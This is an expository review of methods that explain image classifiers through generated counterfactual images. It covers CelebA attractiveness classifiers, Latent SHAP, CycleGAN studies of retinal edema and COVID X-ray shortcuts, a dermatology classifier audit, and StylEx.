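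The score for gender may also include the effects of other properties. In CelebA, the label "Male" has a correlation of −0.67 with heavy make-up and −0.79 with lipstick. STGAN has no setting for either. If it removes a woman's lipstick when it makes her look like a man, the gender score includes the effect of the lipstick. Otherwise, that effect is counted in the unlabelled remainder. The bar charts that de Mijolla and colleagues published cannot show which of these happened, though the edited faces might.

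De Mijolla and colleagues also explained the network's output for two individual photographs. In these explanations, only the remainder distinguishes people whose attributes all match. Thirteen yes-or-no attributes have 8,192 possible combinations, so CelebA has an average of about 25 photographs per combination.

The open-mouth classifier, where the heat maps had worked, would be a good test for a translator because the right answer is known. STGAN can open and close mouths, so that one attribute should get nearly all the credit.

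### One face compared with another

Lahiri and colleagues explained a different "attractive" classifier, built on the image network VGG. Their faces came from StyleGAN2, a GAN that makes detailed portraits. They trained a small network, called a shift predictor, to edit the faces. It takes a face's latent code $z$ and a list of requests, where +1 means more of an attribute, −1 means less and 0 means no request. It outputs a new code $\hat z$, which StyleGAN2 turns into the edited face.

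The shift predictor trains on random codes and needs no labels for the generated faces, because an attribute predictor trained on CelebA checks the results. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_a + 0.09\,\lVert \hat z - z \rVert$$

The first term penalises a face that lacks the requested attributes, and the second penalises a code that has moved far from the original. With five attributes there are only 32 coalitions, and each corresponds to one picture, so the Shapley values can be computed without sampling.

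Lahiri and colleagues report scores for four faces. The table shows the direction of each edit and its contribution to the change in the classifier's output.

| Face | Youth | Heavy make-up | Blond hair | Baldness | Masculinity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | less, −0.28 | less, −0.02 | less, −0.03 | more, −0.34 | more, +0.07 | −0.60 |
| 2 | less, −0.20 | less, −0.07 | less, −0.03 | more, −0.23 | less, −0.04 | −0.57 |
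| 3 | more, +0.23 | more, +0.37 | more, +0.15 | less, +0.10 | more, −0.05 | +0.80 |
| 4 | more, +0.16 | more, +0.18 | more, +0.13 | less, +0.23 | less, +0.09 | +0.79 |

Face 1 is the portrait whose output fell from 0.73 to 0.12. The contributions of baldness and ageing together slightly exceed the whole fall of 0.61, because the more masculine appearance offset part of it. (The scores add up to 0.60 because of rounding.)

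Faces 1 and 3 both became more masculine, but this raised the classifier's output for face 1 and lowered it for face 3. All four scores fit a pattern that Park and He found in CelebA's labels, where men are labelled "attractive" more often than women only in the cluster that combines ageing, facial hair and extra weight (about 10% against 6%). A masculine appearance was an advantage for faces 1 and 2, which became older and balder, and a disadvantage for faces 3 and 4, which became younger and more made-up. The cluster contains few women, and four faces are too few to establish what the classifier learnt, but an interaction between masculinity and these other traits would explain why the effect of masculinity changes sign.

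### How often an edit changes the decision

A change in the output may or may not change the classifier's decision. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, used the same kind of shift predictor to measure flip rates, meaning the share of edited images for which the decision changes. They defined two scores:

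$$\text{NEC} = P(\hat y_{A \leftarrow \hat a} \mid a, y) \qquad \text{SUF} = P(y_{A \leftarrow a} \mid \hat a, \hat y)$$

Here $y$ is the decision "attractive" and $\hat y$ is "unattractive", while $a$ and $\hat a$ mean that attribute $A$ is present or absent. The arrow means that an edit sets the attribute. The probability of necessity (NEC) is the share of faces classified as attractive that become unattractive to the classifier when the edit removes the attribute. The probability of sufficiency (SUF) is the share of faces classified as unattractive that become attractive to it when the edit adds the attribute. Alipour and colleagues computed both scores for increases and for decreases of each attribute.

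On 200 generated faces, the changes most likely to turn a classification of "attractive" into "unattractive" were adding baldness, a mustache or masculinity and removing youth, make-up or blond hair. The most effective changes in the other direction were adding make-up, blond hair or youth and reducing masculinity or baldness.

Alipour and colleagues checked the scores on a classifier whose workings they knew, a logistic regression that adds up weighted attribute values. Attributes with large negative weights, such as baldness, had high necessity scores when increased, and those with large positive weights, such as youth, had high sufficiency scores. But the attribute values came from the same kind of predictor used to train the editor, so the check shows that the scores are computed sensibly, not that an edit described as "more baldness" changes only baldness. They list this as a drawback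 of their method, and they also assume in their calculation that the attributes are independent.

In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) returned to editing real photographs, using StarGAN as the translator. They explained two classifiers, both more than 80% accurate and built on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. One classified faces as young or old. Among faces it had classified as young, adding grey hair changed the decision for 32%, and adding eyeglasses changed it for 0.2%. Grey hair changed the decision for 58% of the men and 18% of the women. Bjøru and colleagues note that the grey-haired pictures were of relatively poor quality, which may have contributed to the effect.

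The other classifier was for attractiveness. The table shows flip rates for young people whom it had classified as unattractive.

| Edit | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a big nose | 57% | 15% |
| Add a pointy nose | 35% | 31% |
| Add a smile | 24% | 18% |
| Add bushy eyebrows | 18% | 11% |
| Add stubble | 14% | 12% |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 9% | 21% |
| Add arched eyebrows | 3% | 0.3% |

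The result for stubble on women is suspicious. The classifier may really respond this way, but it seems more likely that StarGAN changed something else too. Bjøru and colleagues describe how this could happen. StarGAN has only two age categories, so when the person in a photograph is at the older end of "young" and the age setting is kept at "young", it may make them look younger. If that changes the classifier's decision, the change is wrongly attributed to the stubble. They assume the effect is negligible in their examples, but expect that it won't be in general.

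They compared these results with those from TCAV, which finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates photographs with an attribute from photographs without it. TCAV then reports the share of photographs for which a small step in that direction would raise the output for a class. For arched eyebrows this share was 99.5% for women and 97.7% for men, which made them the most favourable attribute by this measure. But in the edited pictures, adding arched eyebrows almost never helped, and removing them helped more often.

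Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV picked up other attributes that accompany arched eyebrows in the photographs from which it learns its direction. Make-up is an obvious candidate, because Park and He found it in the same cluster as arched eyebrows. TCAV also counts every increase in the output, however small, while a flip requires the output to cross the decision boundary. But this difference can't explain why removing arched eyebrows helped.

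Bjøru and colleagues also show that changing one attribute can mean changing it alone or also changing the attributes it affects. When they used StarGAN to add only make-up to images of young women classified as unattractive, 35% were reclassified as attractive. The figure rose to 41% when they used a causal model in which make-up can also make a nose look more pointed and eyebrows more arched, and let those attributes change as well. The first figure measures the classifier's response to make-up itself, while the second estimates what would happen if the women wore it, provided the causal model is right.

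### Latent SHAP and the missing inverse

All of these studies need a model that can produce the edited face. In *Latent SHAP*, Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022) object that this is usually impractical. (SHAP is a widely used method for estimating Shapley values.) Finding out how a classifier would respond to a different list of named features requires turning that list back into pixels. Thousands of different faces fit the description "young, smiling, no eyeglasses", so the intended face can't be recovered from the list. Bitton and colleagues cite de Mijolla and colleagues' framework as one that depends on converting features back into an image.

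Latent SHAP needs only a one-way attribute predictor, which takes an image and names its attributes. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Draw a background sample of photographs and predict the attributes of each one.
2. Write down the attribute lists that the Shapley calculation requires. In each list, the coalition's attributes come from the explained face and the others from a background photograph. Most of these lists have no picture to go with them.
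3. Build a pool of pictures by copying some pixels from the explained photograph into the background photographs. Run the attribute predictor and the classifier on every picture in the pool.
4. Estimate the classifier's output for each required list as a weighted average of its outputs on the pool, giving more weight to pictures with similar attributes.
5. Average these estimates for each coalition and fit a linear model to the averages, using weights based on the Shapley formula. The coefficients of the model are the scores.

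Step 4 replaces the translator. If $a$ is the required list and $a_j$ is the list predicted for picture $x_j$ in the pool, the estimate is

$$\hat f(a) = \sum_j w_j\, f(x_j), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\pi(a, a_j)}}{\sum_k e^{\pi(a, a_k)}}, \qquad \pi(a, a_j) = e^{-D(a, a_j)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $D$ is the distance between two lists and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The similarity $\pi$ is always between 0 and 1, so under this formula the most similar picture can weigh at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as much as the least similar one. With a large pool, the estimates will therefore stay fairly close to the overall average, and the scores may come out too small.

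Bitton and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. They drew 1,000 points of eight numbers each and labelled a point 1 if its first four numbers had a larger sum than its last four. A logistic regression predicted the labels with 98.2% accuracy. They used principal components as the "named features". These are weighted sums of the original numbers and can be converted back exactly, so the researchers could compute ordinary SHAP scores and compare them with those from Latent SHAP.

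Bitton and colleagues measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. With 200 background examples, the similarity averaged 0.93 over 500 test points. A simpler method, which computed scores for the original numbers and then converted them, did very poorly. When they added a little noise to the named features, to imitate an imperfect attribute predictor, the similarity for Latent SHAP was between 0.78 and 0.9, provided the background sample was large enough.

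These are good results, but the problem was easy, with eight inputs and a nearly linear classifier. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the scores, so it wouldn't show whether they were all too small.

Bitton and colleagues trained a deeper "attractive" classifier, with 13 convolutional layers, and a similar network to predict the other 39 attributes. Their F1 scores were 78.5% and 82.7%, respectively. (An F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.) Heavy make-up raised the "attractive" classifier's output, and "male" lowered it. The local scores depended on the number of background photographs. For one face, high cheekbones were the seventh most important attribute with 50 background photographs but dropped out of the top nine with 150.

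The global scores match the correlations between each attribute and the "attractive" label. Bitton and colleagues present this match as a success, but it is weak evidence for the method. The estimates come from pictures that happen to have similar attributes, so the scores would tend to follow correlations in the data whether or not the classifier uses those attributes.

Malach, Meiseles and colleagues (2025) repeat the objection about inverses in the journal version, *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations*. They add a second controlled test, on the dSprites dataset, and examples from language processing and cybersecurity.

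### What a translator offers in reply, and what it costs

The objection applies to any model that has to build a face from named attributes alone, but a translator starts from a complete photograph. Bjøru and colleagues write an image as $x = \alpha(z, w)$, where $z$ is the list of named attributes, $w$ is everything else and $\alpha$ is the function that combines them into a picture. Many faces share the same $z$, so it takes both $z$ and $w$ to determine one picture. STGAN and StarGAN get $w$ from the input photograph.

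This is a shortcut, because the photograph also contains the old values of the named attributes, which the translator has to overwrite completely. To check that StarGAN did this, Bjøru and colleagues only looked at samples of its output.

In return, a translator can separate attributes that usually occur together, such as lipstick and eye make-up, whereas Latent SHAP relies on pictures in which they mostly appear together. Unlike Latent SHAP's estimates, a translator's edits are also pictures that a viewer can inspect, discarding any bad ones.

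Using a translator has considerable drawbacks. STGAN covers 13 attributes, whereas Latent SHAP used 39 and could add any attribute that a network can learn to recognise. Both need labelled photographs, but a translator must also learn to generate images. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) needed three days on four graphics processors to adapt StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2, to CelebA, even though the model had already been trained on other faces. The adapted model still could not reproduce some photographs closely, and changed the person's profile, eyes or hair.

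Another problem is that researchers usually train the classifier and the translator on the same photographs, as Bjøru and colleagues did. If two unrelated attributes occur together in those photographs, the classifier may learn to rely on the wrong one, and the translator may learn to change both as if they were one attribute. Someone reading the explanation would then miss the classifier's mistake. To reduce this risk, Bjøru and colleagues recommend using a broad list of attributes, since a translator that has to control both separately is less likely to confuse them.

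### Why the studies disagree about gender

De Mijolla and colleagues found that gender was the most important attribute. Lahiri and colleagues found that it was one of the least important, with scores between 0.04 and 0.09 in magnitude, and that their direction varied. Bitton and colleagues found that being male clearly lowered the classifier's output. These results are compatible because the studies differ in almost every respect that affects a score.

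| | Classifier | Features scored | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Mijolla and colleagues | small network, five layers | 13 attributes and the remainder | other CelebA photographs |
| Lahiri and colleagues | network built on VGG | 5 attributes | one edited version of the same face |
| Bitton and colleagues | deeper network, 14 layers | 39 attributes | a background sample of photographs |

An attribute can be credited only if it is on the list of features. Lahiri and colleagues score heavy make-up separately from gender, so make-up is credited with some changes that STGAN's gender edit might also include. Heavy make-up scores 0.37 for face 3, the largest score in their table. Goldwasser and Hooker left "male" and "young" off their list to concentrate on concrete facial features. They moved a face's latent code in the direction that changed the classifier's output until the decision flipped,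 then used attribute predictors to measure what had changed in the picture. This requires access to the classifier's gradients, so the classifier isn't a black box. Across 100 faces, the main changes associated with attractiveness were make-up, lipstick, arched eyebrows, lower weight and a slimmer nose. Gender couldn't appear in these results, but make-up and lipstick are the two attributes most closely tied to it.

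A short list of labels can also miss the change. When Goldwasser and Hooker applied the method to a gender classifier, one edited face had much shorter hair. CelebA has no label for hair length, so no score measured it. In other examples, the label for wavy hair served as a rough substitute.

An attribute's credit also depends on the reference. As with youth in the worked example, an attribute gets little credit when most of the reference photographs match the explained face on it. If few of them show bald people, having hair gets little credit. Lahiri and colleagues compare the face with a version made bald, so they measure the full effect. A rare attribute can therefore dominate their table but rank low globally. Gender varies much more across CelebA, so it doesn't lose its influence in this way.

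Averaging can also hide opposite effects. Park and He trained separate models for women and men to predict the "attractive" label from the other attributes. Smiling, lipstick and an oval face generally raised the prediction for women and lowered it for men. A single score for smiling across all faces would therefore depend on the proportion of women in the sample.

Finally, the classifiers themselves may differ. Park and He's model predicted the "attractive" label from the 39 other labels alone with 79% accuracy, about the same as de Mijolla and colleagues' network. Many of those labels overlap, so two networks could match the "attractive" label equally well while one relies more on make-up and the other on the shape of the face. To find out how much of the disagreement is due to the classifiers, someone would have to apply one method, with one list of features and one reference, to all of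 them.

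## Can translation between two classes reveal features that nobody has labelled?

The face studies could score only the attributes labelled in CelebA. This is a bigger limitation with medical images, where a dataset may record little more than the diagnosis and a classifier may rely on a sign that no doctor has described. CycleGAN needs no attribute labels, only two sets of images, for example with and without a disease. It changes all the differences between the sets at once, but people can compare the images before and after translation, name the changes they see, and then measure or test each one.

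### An unexplained retinal classifier

Diabetic macular edema is a swelling of the macula, the central part of the retina, and a leading cause of preventable blindness. The most reliable diagnosis comes from optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the retina in three dimensions. These scans are expensive and not available everywhere, so screening generally relies on colour photographs of the back of the eye. These don't show how thick the retina is, so experts look for hard exudates, yellow deposits of fat that often accompany the swelling. This method misses many cases and gives many false alarms.

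In *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020) trained a network to detect diabetic macular edema in fundus photographs, using labels that experts had taken from OCT scans. It reached an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.85. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A network with the same architecture and training photographs reached only 0.74 when its labels came from experts' reading of the photographs. The photographs therefore had to contain some sign of edema that the experts weren't using.

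Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) aimed to identify that sign in *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*. They had 7,072 photographs, each with an OCT scan taken at the same time. They first retrained the network, which reached an AUC of 0.847.

To find where in the photograph the information was, they cut out circles of various sizes around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and around the fovea, a small pit at the centre of the macula where vision is sharpest. They trained a new network on each of the 16 resulting sets of images. Most of the information came from the area around the fovea. Heat maps also highlighted this area for the network trained on scan labels, but they highlighted the exudates for the network trained on experts' readings. Neither method could show what about the fovea mattered.

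### Making a small change visible

Narayanaswamy and colleagues then trained a CycleGAN to translate between photographs with and without edema. To preserve fine detail, they gave pixels a direct path from input to output and made the generators compute a correction to the photograph instead of a new picture. This made it easy for the translator to copy whatever was irrelevant to the difference between the classes. It quickly learnt to return its input unchanged, and only afterwards began to make subtle changes.

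Narayanaswamy and colleagues checked the results on 200 photographs, using a classifier that had played no part in training the translator. They considered this separation necessary because a translator trained together with the classifier might learn to encode the class directly in its pictures. A perfect exchange of the two classes would have reversed the classifier's ranking of the photographs and lowered its AUC from 0.85 to 0.15. The AUC did fall, and it kept falling when they repeated the translation.

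Narayanaswamy and colleagues fed each translated photograph back into the same generator for up to four passes. Each pass exaggerated the differences further, making them easier to see. When translating towards edema, the generator consistently added hard exudates and brightened the area around the fovea. In the other direction, it removed exudates and darkened that area.

The exudates were expected, but the change in brightness was new. It was so slight that people could see it only after several passes, and most clearly in an animation. Yet a single pass seemed enough to change the classifier's answer.

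### From a visible change to a measured feature

The impression that the fovea gets brighter is only a hypothesis about what distinguishes the two classes. To test it on the real photographs, Narayanaswamy and colleagues drew ten concentric circles around the fovea and computed the average red, green and blue intensity within each. They then trained two simple classifiers, a linear one and a neural network with a single hidden layer, to predict the scan labels from these 30 numbers. For comparison, they also trained both classifiers on the presence or absence of hard exudates alone, and on exudates and colours together.

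| Features | AUC, linear classifier | AUC, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour averages around the fovea | 0.724 | 0.763 |
| Presence of hard exudates | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| Both | 0.814 | 0.822 |

The full network's AUC was 0.847. Exudates alone gave almost exactly the same AUC as the network trained on experts' readings (0.74), which suggests that the latter learnt little beyond what the experts look for. Adding the colour averages raised the AUC to 0.822, closing about three quarters of the gap between exudates alone and the full network.

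These results don't depend on the quality of the translated pictures. The researchers used the translations only to choose what to measure, and took all the measurements from real photographs. A faulty translation could have led them to measure something uninformative, but it couldn't have produced the higher AUC. The study is therefore good evidence that the colours around the fovea carry information about edema that exudates don't.

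The similar accuracy is weaker evidence about what the network uses, since two models can be about equally accurate while using different features. The 30 colour averages also contain more than the brightness of the fovea, and could reflect the camera's settings or the natural colour of the patient's retina. Narayanaswamy and colleagues don't report a direct test, such as brightening only the fovea and running the network on the result, and in their translated photographs the exudates changed too. But the cropped photographs and the heat maps both indicate that the network uses something near the fovea, and colour is the best candidate so far.

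The cause of the brightening is also uncertain. Narayanaswamy and colleagues believe that the swelling alters the foveal pit, which changes how the surface of the retina reflects light, but they say this still needs checking against paired scans and photographs. Part of the network's accuracy is also unexplained. This part is only 0.025 for the network in the comparison, but a version that also learnt to predict other information about the patients reached 0.89.

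Narayanaswamy and colleagues checked their translations as a group, whereas the method in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) checks each image. It trains a separate CycleGAN for each pair of classes and keeps a translated image only if the classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 0.8. Every image that passes must contain some change that affects the classifier's output, but it may also contain changes that don't. The number of CycleGANs grows quickly with the number of classes, since ten classes form 45 pairs.

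### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

The differences that a CycleGAN finds may have nothing to do with medicine. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams published networks that seemed to detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) pointed out that many of the training sets combined images of infected patients from one source with images of uninfected patients from another. Any systematic difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis, even the style of the lettering on the image.

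DeGrave and colleagues assembled a similar dataset and trained networks on it. The 408 images of infected patients came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 images of uninfected patients came from a single American hospital. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes a later version of the study, reports an AUC of 0.99 on new images from the same sources. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the AUC was only 0.76.

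To see what the networks could be using, DeGrave and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to make X-rays of infected patients look like those of uninfected patients, and the reverse. The CycleGAN made the lungs clearer or cloudier, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease. But it also often added or removed the markers that label the left or right side of the body, and it changed the brightness of the image borders, which varies with the patient's position.

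The networks reliably assigned the translated images to the new class. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that the CycleGAN had changed most of the features the networks used. It could also have changed features the networks didn't use.

DeGrave and colleagues therefore tested individual features by cutting and pasting parts of real X-rays. In one example, replacing the side marker on an uninfected patient's X-ray with one from an infected patient's raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to one half. They repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size, and hardly any had as large an effect. Moving the shoulder region to the top of the image also raised the estimate. They report that both effects also appeared in a random sample of the X-rays.

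DeGrave and colleagues cropped the side markers out of the X-rays and retrained the networks, but this didn't improve accuracy on images from other hospitals, probably because many other shortcuts remained. Better data helped more. A network trained on infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals and period reached an AUC of 0.80 on outside images, compared with 0.70 for one trained on about twenty times as many images from less closely matched sources.

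Some of the remaining shortcuts may be hard to see in translated images. A patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam affect the whole image, and neither the heat maps nor the CycleGAN showed them clearly. But when DeGrave and colleagues retrained the same kind of network to recognise these two properties, its AUC was above 0.94 for both, even on images from other hospitals. Infection was more common among the men in both datasets, so recognising sex would have helped a network predict the diagnosis.

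### How the skin-cancer audit made its images

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (preprint, May 2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained the translator on the data, with the classifier's output as a guide. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, appeared that December.

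They examined five classifiers on the task of telling melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier
- ModelDerm, an academic classifier from 2018, a later version of which gained approval for use in Europe
- Scanoma, a smartphone app
- Smart Skin Cancer Detection, another smartphone app
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition

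One set contained 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. Another contained 889 clinical images from ordinary cameras. None of the classifiers performed satisfactorily on a third set of 282 clinical images, the only set known not to overlap with their training data.

DeGrave and colleagues adapted an existing method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. Its generator takes an image and a request, as StarGAN's does, but the request is for a certain output from the classifier instead of an attribute such as blond hair. There are ten possible requests, from 0.05 (almost certainly benign) to 0.95 (almost certainly malignant). The generator's loss has three parts:

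$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{GAN} + \mathcal{L}_f + 3\,\mathcal{L}_{rec}$$

The first part rewards realistic pictures. The second penalises a picture if the classifier's output for it differs from the requested output. The third penalises the generator if it alters an image that already gets the requested output, or if it fails to restore the original when translating back. The earlier method gave this third part a weight of 100, but DeGrave and colleagues lowered it to 3 so that people could see the changes.

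They also changed the discriminator. In the earlier version, it compared each generated picture with real images to which the classifier had given the requested output. This pushed the generator to copy anything typical of those images, whether or not the classifier used it. The new discriminator compares generated pictures with real images regardless of the classifier's output for them.

DeGrave and colleagues compared the two discriminators using an artificial mark. They trained a classifier on ordinary skin images, then added a red dot to every melanoma in the generator's training images. The classifier's training images didn't contain the dot, so the classifier was unlikely to depend on it. The generator still changed the dot when used with the old discriminator, which would have misled anyone looking for the classifier's features, but it didn't change the dot with the new one.

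### How dermatologists described the changes

The generator made two versions of each image, one with a request of 0.05 and one with a request of 0.95. Comparing these versions with each other rather than with the original reduces the risk of mistaking a general side effect of the generator for a feature of the classifier. For example, if the generator slightly blurs every image, both versions will be blurred.

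DeGrave and colleagues kept a pair only if its two versions fell on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold and two dermatologists found no obvious artefacts. To compare the five classifiers fairly, they used an original image only if its pairs met these criteria for all five. They used 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical images, which gave 960 pairs, one for each image and classifier.

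The two dermatologists then described the pairs independently. They didn't know which classifier a pair belonged to or which version was meant to look malignant. For each pair, they first chose the version that looked more like melanoma, then listed every difference they noticed and noted which version showed more of it. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers turned these descriptions into a list of standard terms, so "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" became one attribute. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from this list or add new terms. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so the 960 pairs would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

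An attribute's score is the share of pairs in which a dermatologist noted it, averaged over the two dermatologists. DeGrave and colleagues assigned the attribute a direction, benign or malignant, if the dermatologists noted it at least twice as often in one version as in the other.

### What the skin classifiers used

Darker pigmentation of the growth was the most common difference for every classifier and both types of image, and appeared in most pairs. It was generally associated with a malignant prediction, in line with medical practice. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. Having more colours also generally counted towards a malignant prediction. The table lists some other differences that the dermatologists noted.

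| Classifier | In the growth | In the surrounding skin or the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | irregular pigment networks | brown spots, pinker skin (towards benign) |
| ModelDerm | redness | hair, skin grooves (towards benign) |
| Scanoma | irregular pigment networks | pinker skin (towards malignant), skin grooves (towards benign) |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | irregular pigment networks, white spots | brown spots, blurriness |
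| SIIM-ISIC | blue-white veil | darker skin (towards malignant), darker image, cooler colours |

Irregular pigment networks and a blue-white veil are recognised signs of melanoma. Most of the properties in the last column have no established role in diagnosing it, and the classifiers often used them differently. Hair usually counted towards a benign prediction in dermoscopic images but sometimes towards a malignant one in clinical images. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier could link hair with melanoma if many of the melanomas in its training images happened to be on hairy skin.

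A feature that looks like a medically irrelevant shortcut may be one that doctors could learn to use. For example, brown spots around a growth can indicate sun damage, which is a risk factor for melanoma, although the diagnostic guidelines don't mention these spots. DeGrave cites earlier work suggesting that classifiers of other skin conditions relied on nearby sun damage. A later study found that this sign helps people diagnose one of those conditions, and that it is more common around melanomas than around harmless moles.

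The image pairs also helped to explain individual mistakes. Scanoma classified one harmless growth as malignant partly because of its dark colour and irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team considered this a reasonable mistake and would have taken a biopsy themselves. Scanoma also classified another harmless growth as malignant, partly because the surrounding skin lacked a visible texture, a reason that is much harder to defend.

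Heat maps revealed much less. DeGrave and colleagues tried three kinds on the same images and learnt only that the classifier might be using the growth, and even that depended on the method.

### How the researchers checked the findings

The most direct check was of pinkness, which the dermatologists had recorded as a property of the surrounding skin. The pinkness often extended evenly across the image, as a change in lighting would. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a formula, without using the generator, and reran the classifiers. Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the image pairs had suggested. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore affect the classifiers' predictions.

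The check also shows that the dermatologists' counts don't measure the size of an effect. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the colour shift changed DeepDerm's output the most, lowering it by 0.17 on average.

Retraining the generator from scratch produced image pairs that differed in the same attributes, so the findings don't seem to be accidents of one training run. But DeGrave and colleagues couldn't test most of the attributes separately, because no available technique could reliably add, say, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else. For those attributes, the evidence comes from the generator's training and the dermatologists' descriptions.

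### Changes that observers miss or misname

A feature can strongly affect a classifier and still appear rarely in the dermatologists' descriptions, because how often they note it also depends on how many images it applies to, how readily the generator changes it and how easy it is to see. The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it changed. DeGrave and colleagues therefore treat the counts as only a rough guide.

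The brightening of the fovea shows that people could easily miss an important change. If Narayanaswamy and colleagues had looked only at single translations, they would probably have noticed the exudates and concluded that the classifier used the same sign as the experts. Repeating the translation helps when a change is faint, but it may not help when people have no concept for the change. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find difficult. DeGrave describes a follow-up study in which hand-designed features explained only part of that ability.

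Observers also can't name a change that the generator never makes. The generator in the skin audit has a similar design to CycleGAN, which handles shape badly, so it may rarely change the size of a growth even if the classifier relies on size. It can also reveal little about things that seldom appear in the images, such as surgical stitches. The method doesn't show how features interact either. A pair may differ in both colour and texture, but the descriptions can't show whether it takes both changes to alter the classifier's output or only one.

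Even when people notice a change, they may mislabel it. The dermatologists often recorded darker surrounding skin in the malignant versions, especially for SIIM-ISIC. This could mean that the classifier is more likely to predict melanoma for people with darker skin, or that it responds to dim lighting. The right fix depends on which explanation is correct, but either problem could harm patients with darker skin, because camera makers have often tuned exposure and colour for light skin. DeGrave and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by changing the brightness of the images in three ways, but the results varied considerably with the method, so the question remained open.

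Describing only what changed in the picture ("the skin is darker") is safer than including a cause ("the patient has darker skin"). People with different expertise may also notice different things. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a panel of technical, medical and social experts who reviewed changes found by StylEx, which automatically searches for a classifier's features. The panel identified associations that technical or clinical experts would probably have missed on their own.

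Measuring the named features gives some indication of how much the observers have missed. In the macular edema study, exudates and colour averages together came within 0.025 of the network's AUC. A much larger gap would have been a clear sign that the list was incomplete. The skin audit has no comparable figure, but researchers could get one by recording the dermatologists' attributes for a set of real images and testing how well a simple model predicts each classifier's output from them. Poor predictions would probably mean that the dermatologists had missed something important or grouped different changes under one name. Good predictions would be less conclusive, because a named attribute can stand in for an unnamed one that usually accompanies it.

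## Can the features be found automatically?

In most of the medical studies, a translator made all the changes between two classes at once, and people had to separate them by eye. StylEx, which Oran Lang and colleagues at Google presented in *Explaining in Style*, separates the changes automatically. It takes an image and returns several versions of it, each with one property changed, and it needs no attribute labels. For a photograph that a classifier labels as a cat, one version might show an open mouth and another drooping ears, each with the classifier's new output next to it. A person still has to name the changes, but can do so one at a time.

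StylEx falls between explicit and implicit features. Like the explicit approach, it represents an image as a list of numbers, or coordinates, but they have no names. STGAN's attributes are named from the start, but it gives no numbers for them that anyone can read off. To learn what a StylEx coordinate means, someone has to shift it and look at the edited pictures. De Mijolla and colleagues' autoencoders also needed this kind of inspection, but StylEx has thousands of coordinates, too many to inspect one by one. It therefore includes a search procedure, AttFind, that picks out the few that affect the classifier most.

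### From an image to style coordinates

The generator in StylEx is a modified StyleGAN2. Each layer applies its own linear formula to the latent code $w$ to produce numbers called style coordinates, which control how that layer affects the image. The style coordinates of all the layers make up StyleSpace. Earlier research had found that a single coordinate often controls a single visible property.

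An ordinary StyleGAN2 invents images from random codes and knows nothing of the classifier. Lang and colleagues added an encoder $E$, which computes $w$ from a given image $x$, and appended the classifier's output $C(x)$ to $w$. Each style coordinate is therefore a linear function of both. The generator $G$ then tries to rebuild the image:

$$x' = G(E(x),\, C(x))$$

The encoder and generator train together on four losses:

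$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{cls}$$

The first, $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$, is the usual adversarial loss. The term $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ comes from StyleGAN2 and encourages steps of equal size in the latent code to change the image by equal amounts. The reconstruction loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \lVert x' - x \rVert_1 + \text{LPIPS}(x', x) + \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert_1$$

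The first part compares the pixels of the original and rebuilt images. LPIPS compares the activations the two images produce in another trained network, which matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. The last part requires the encoder to compute the same code from both images.

The classifier loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

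$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}\big[C(x') \,\Vert\, C(x)\big] = \sum_k C_k(x') \log \frac{C_k(x')}{C_k(x)}$$

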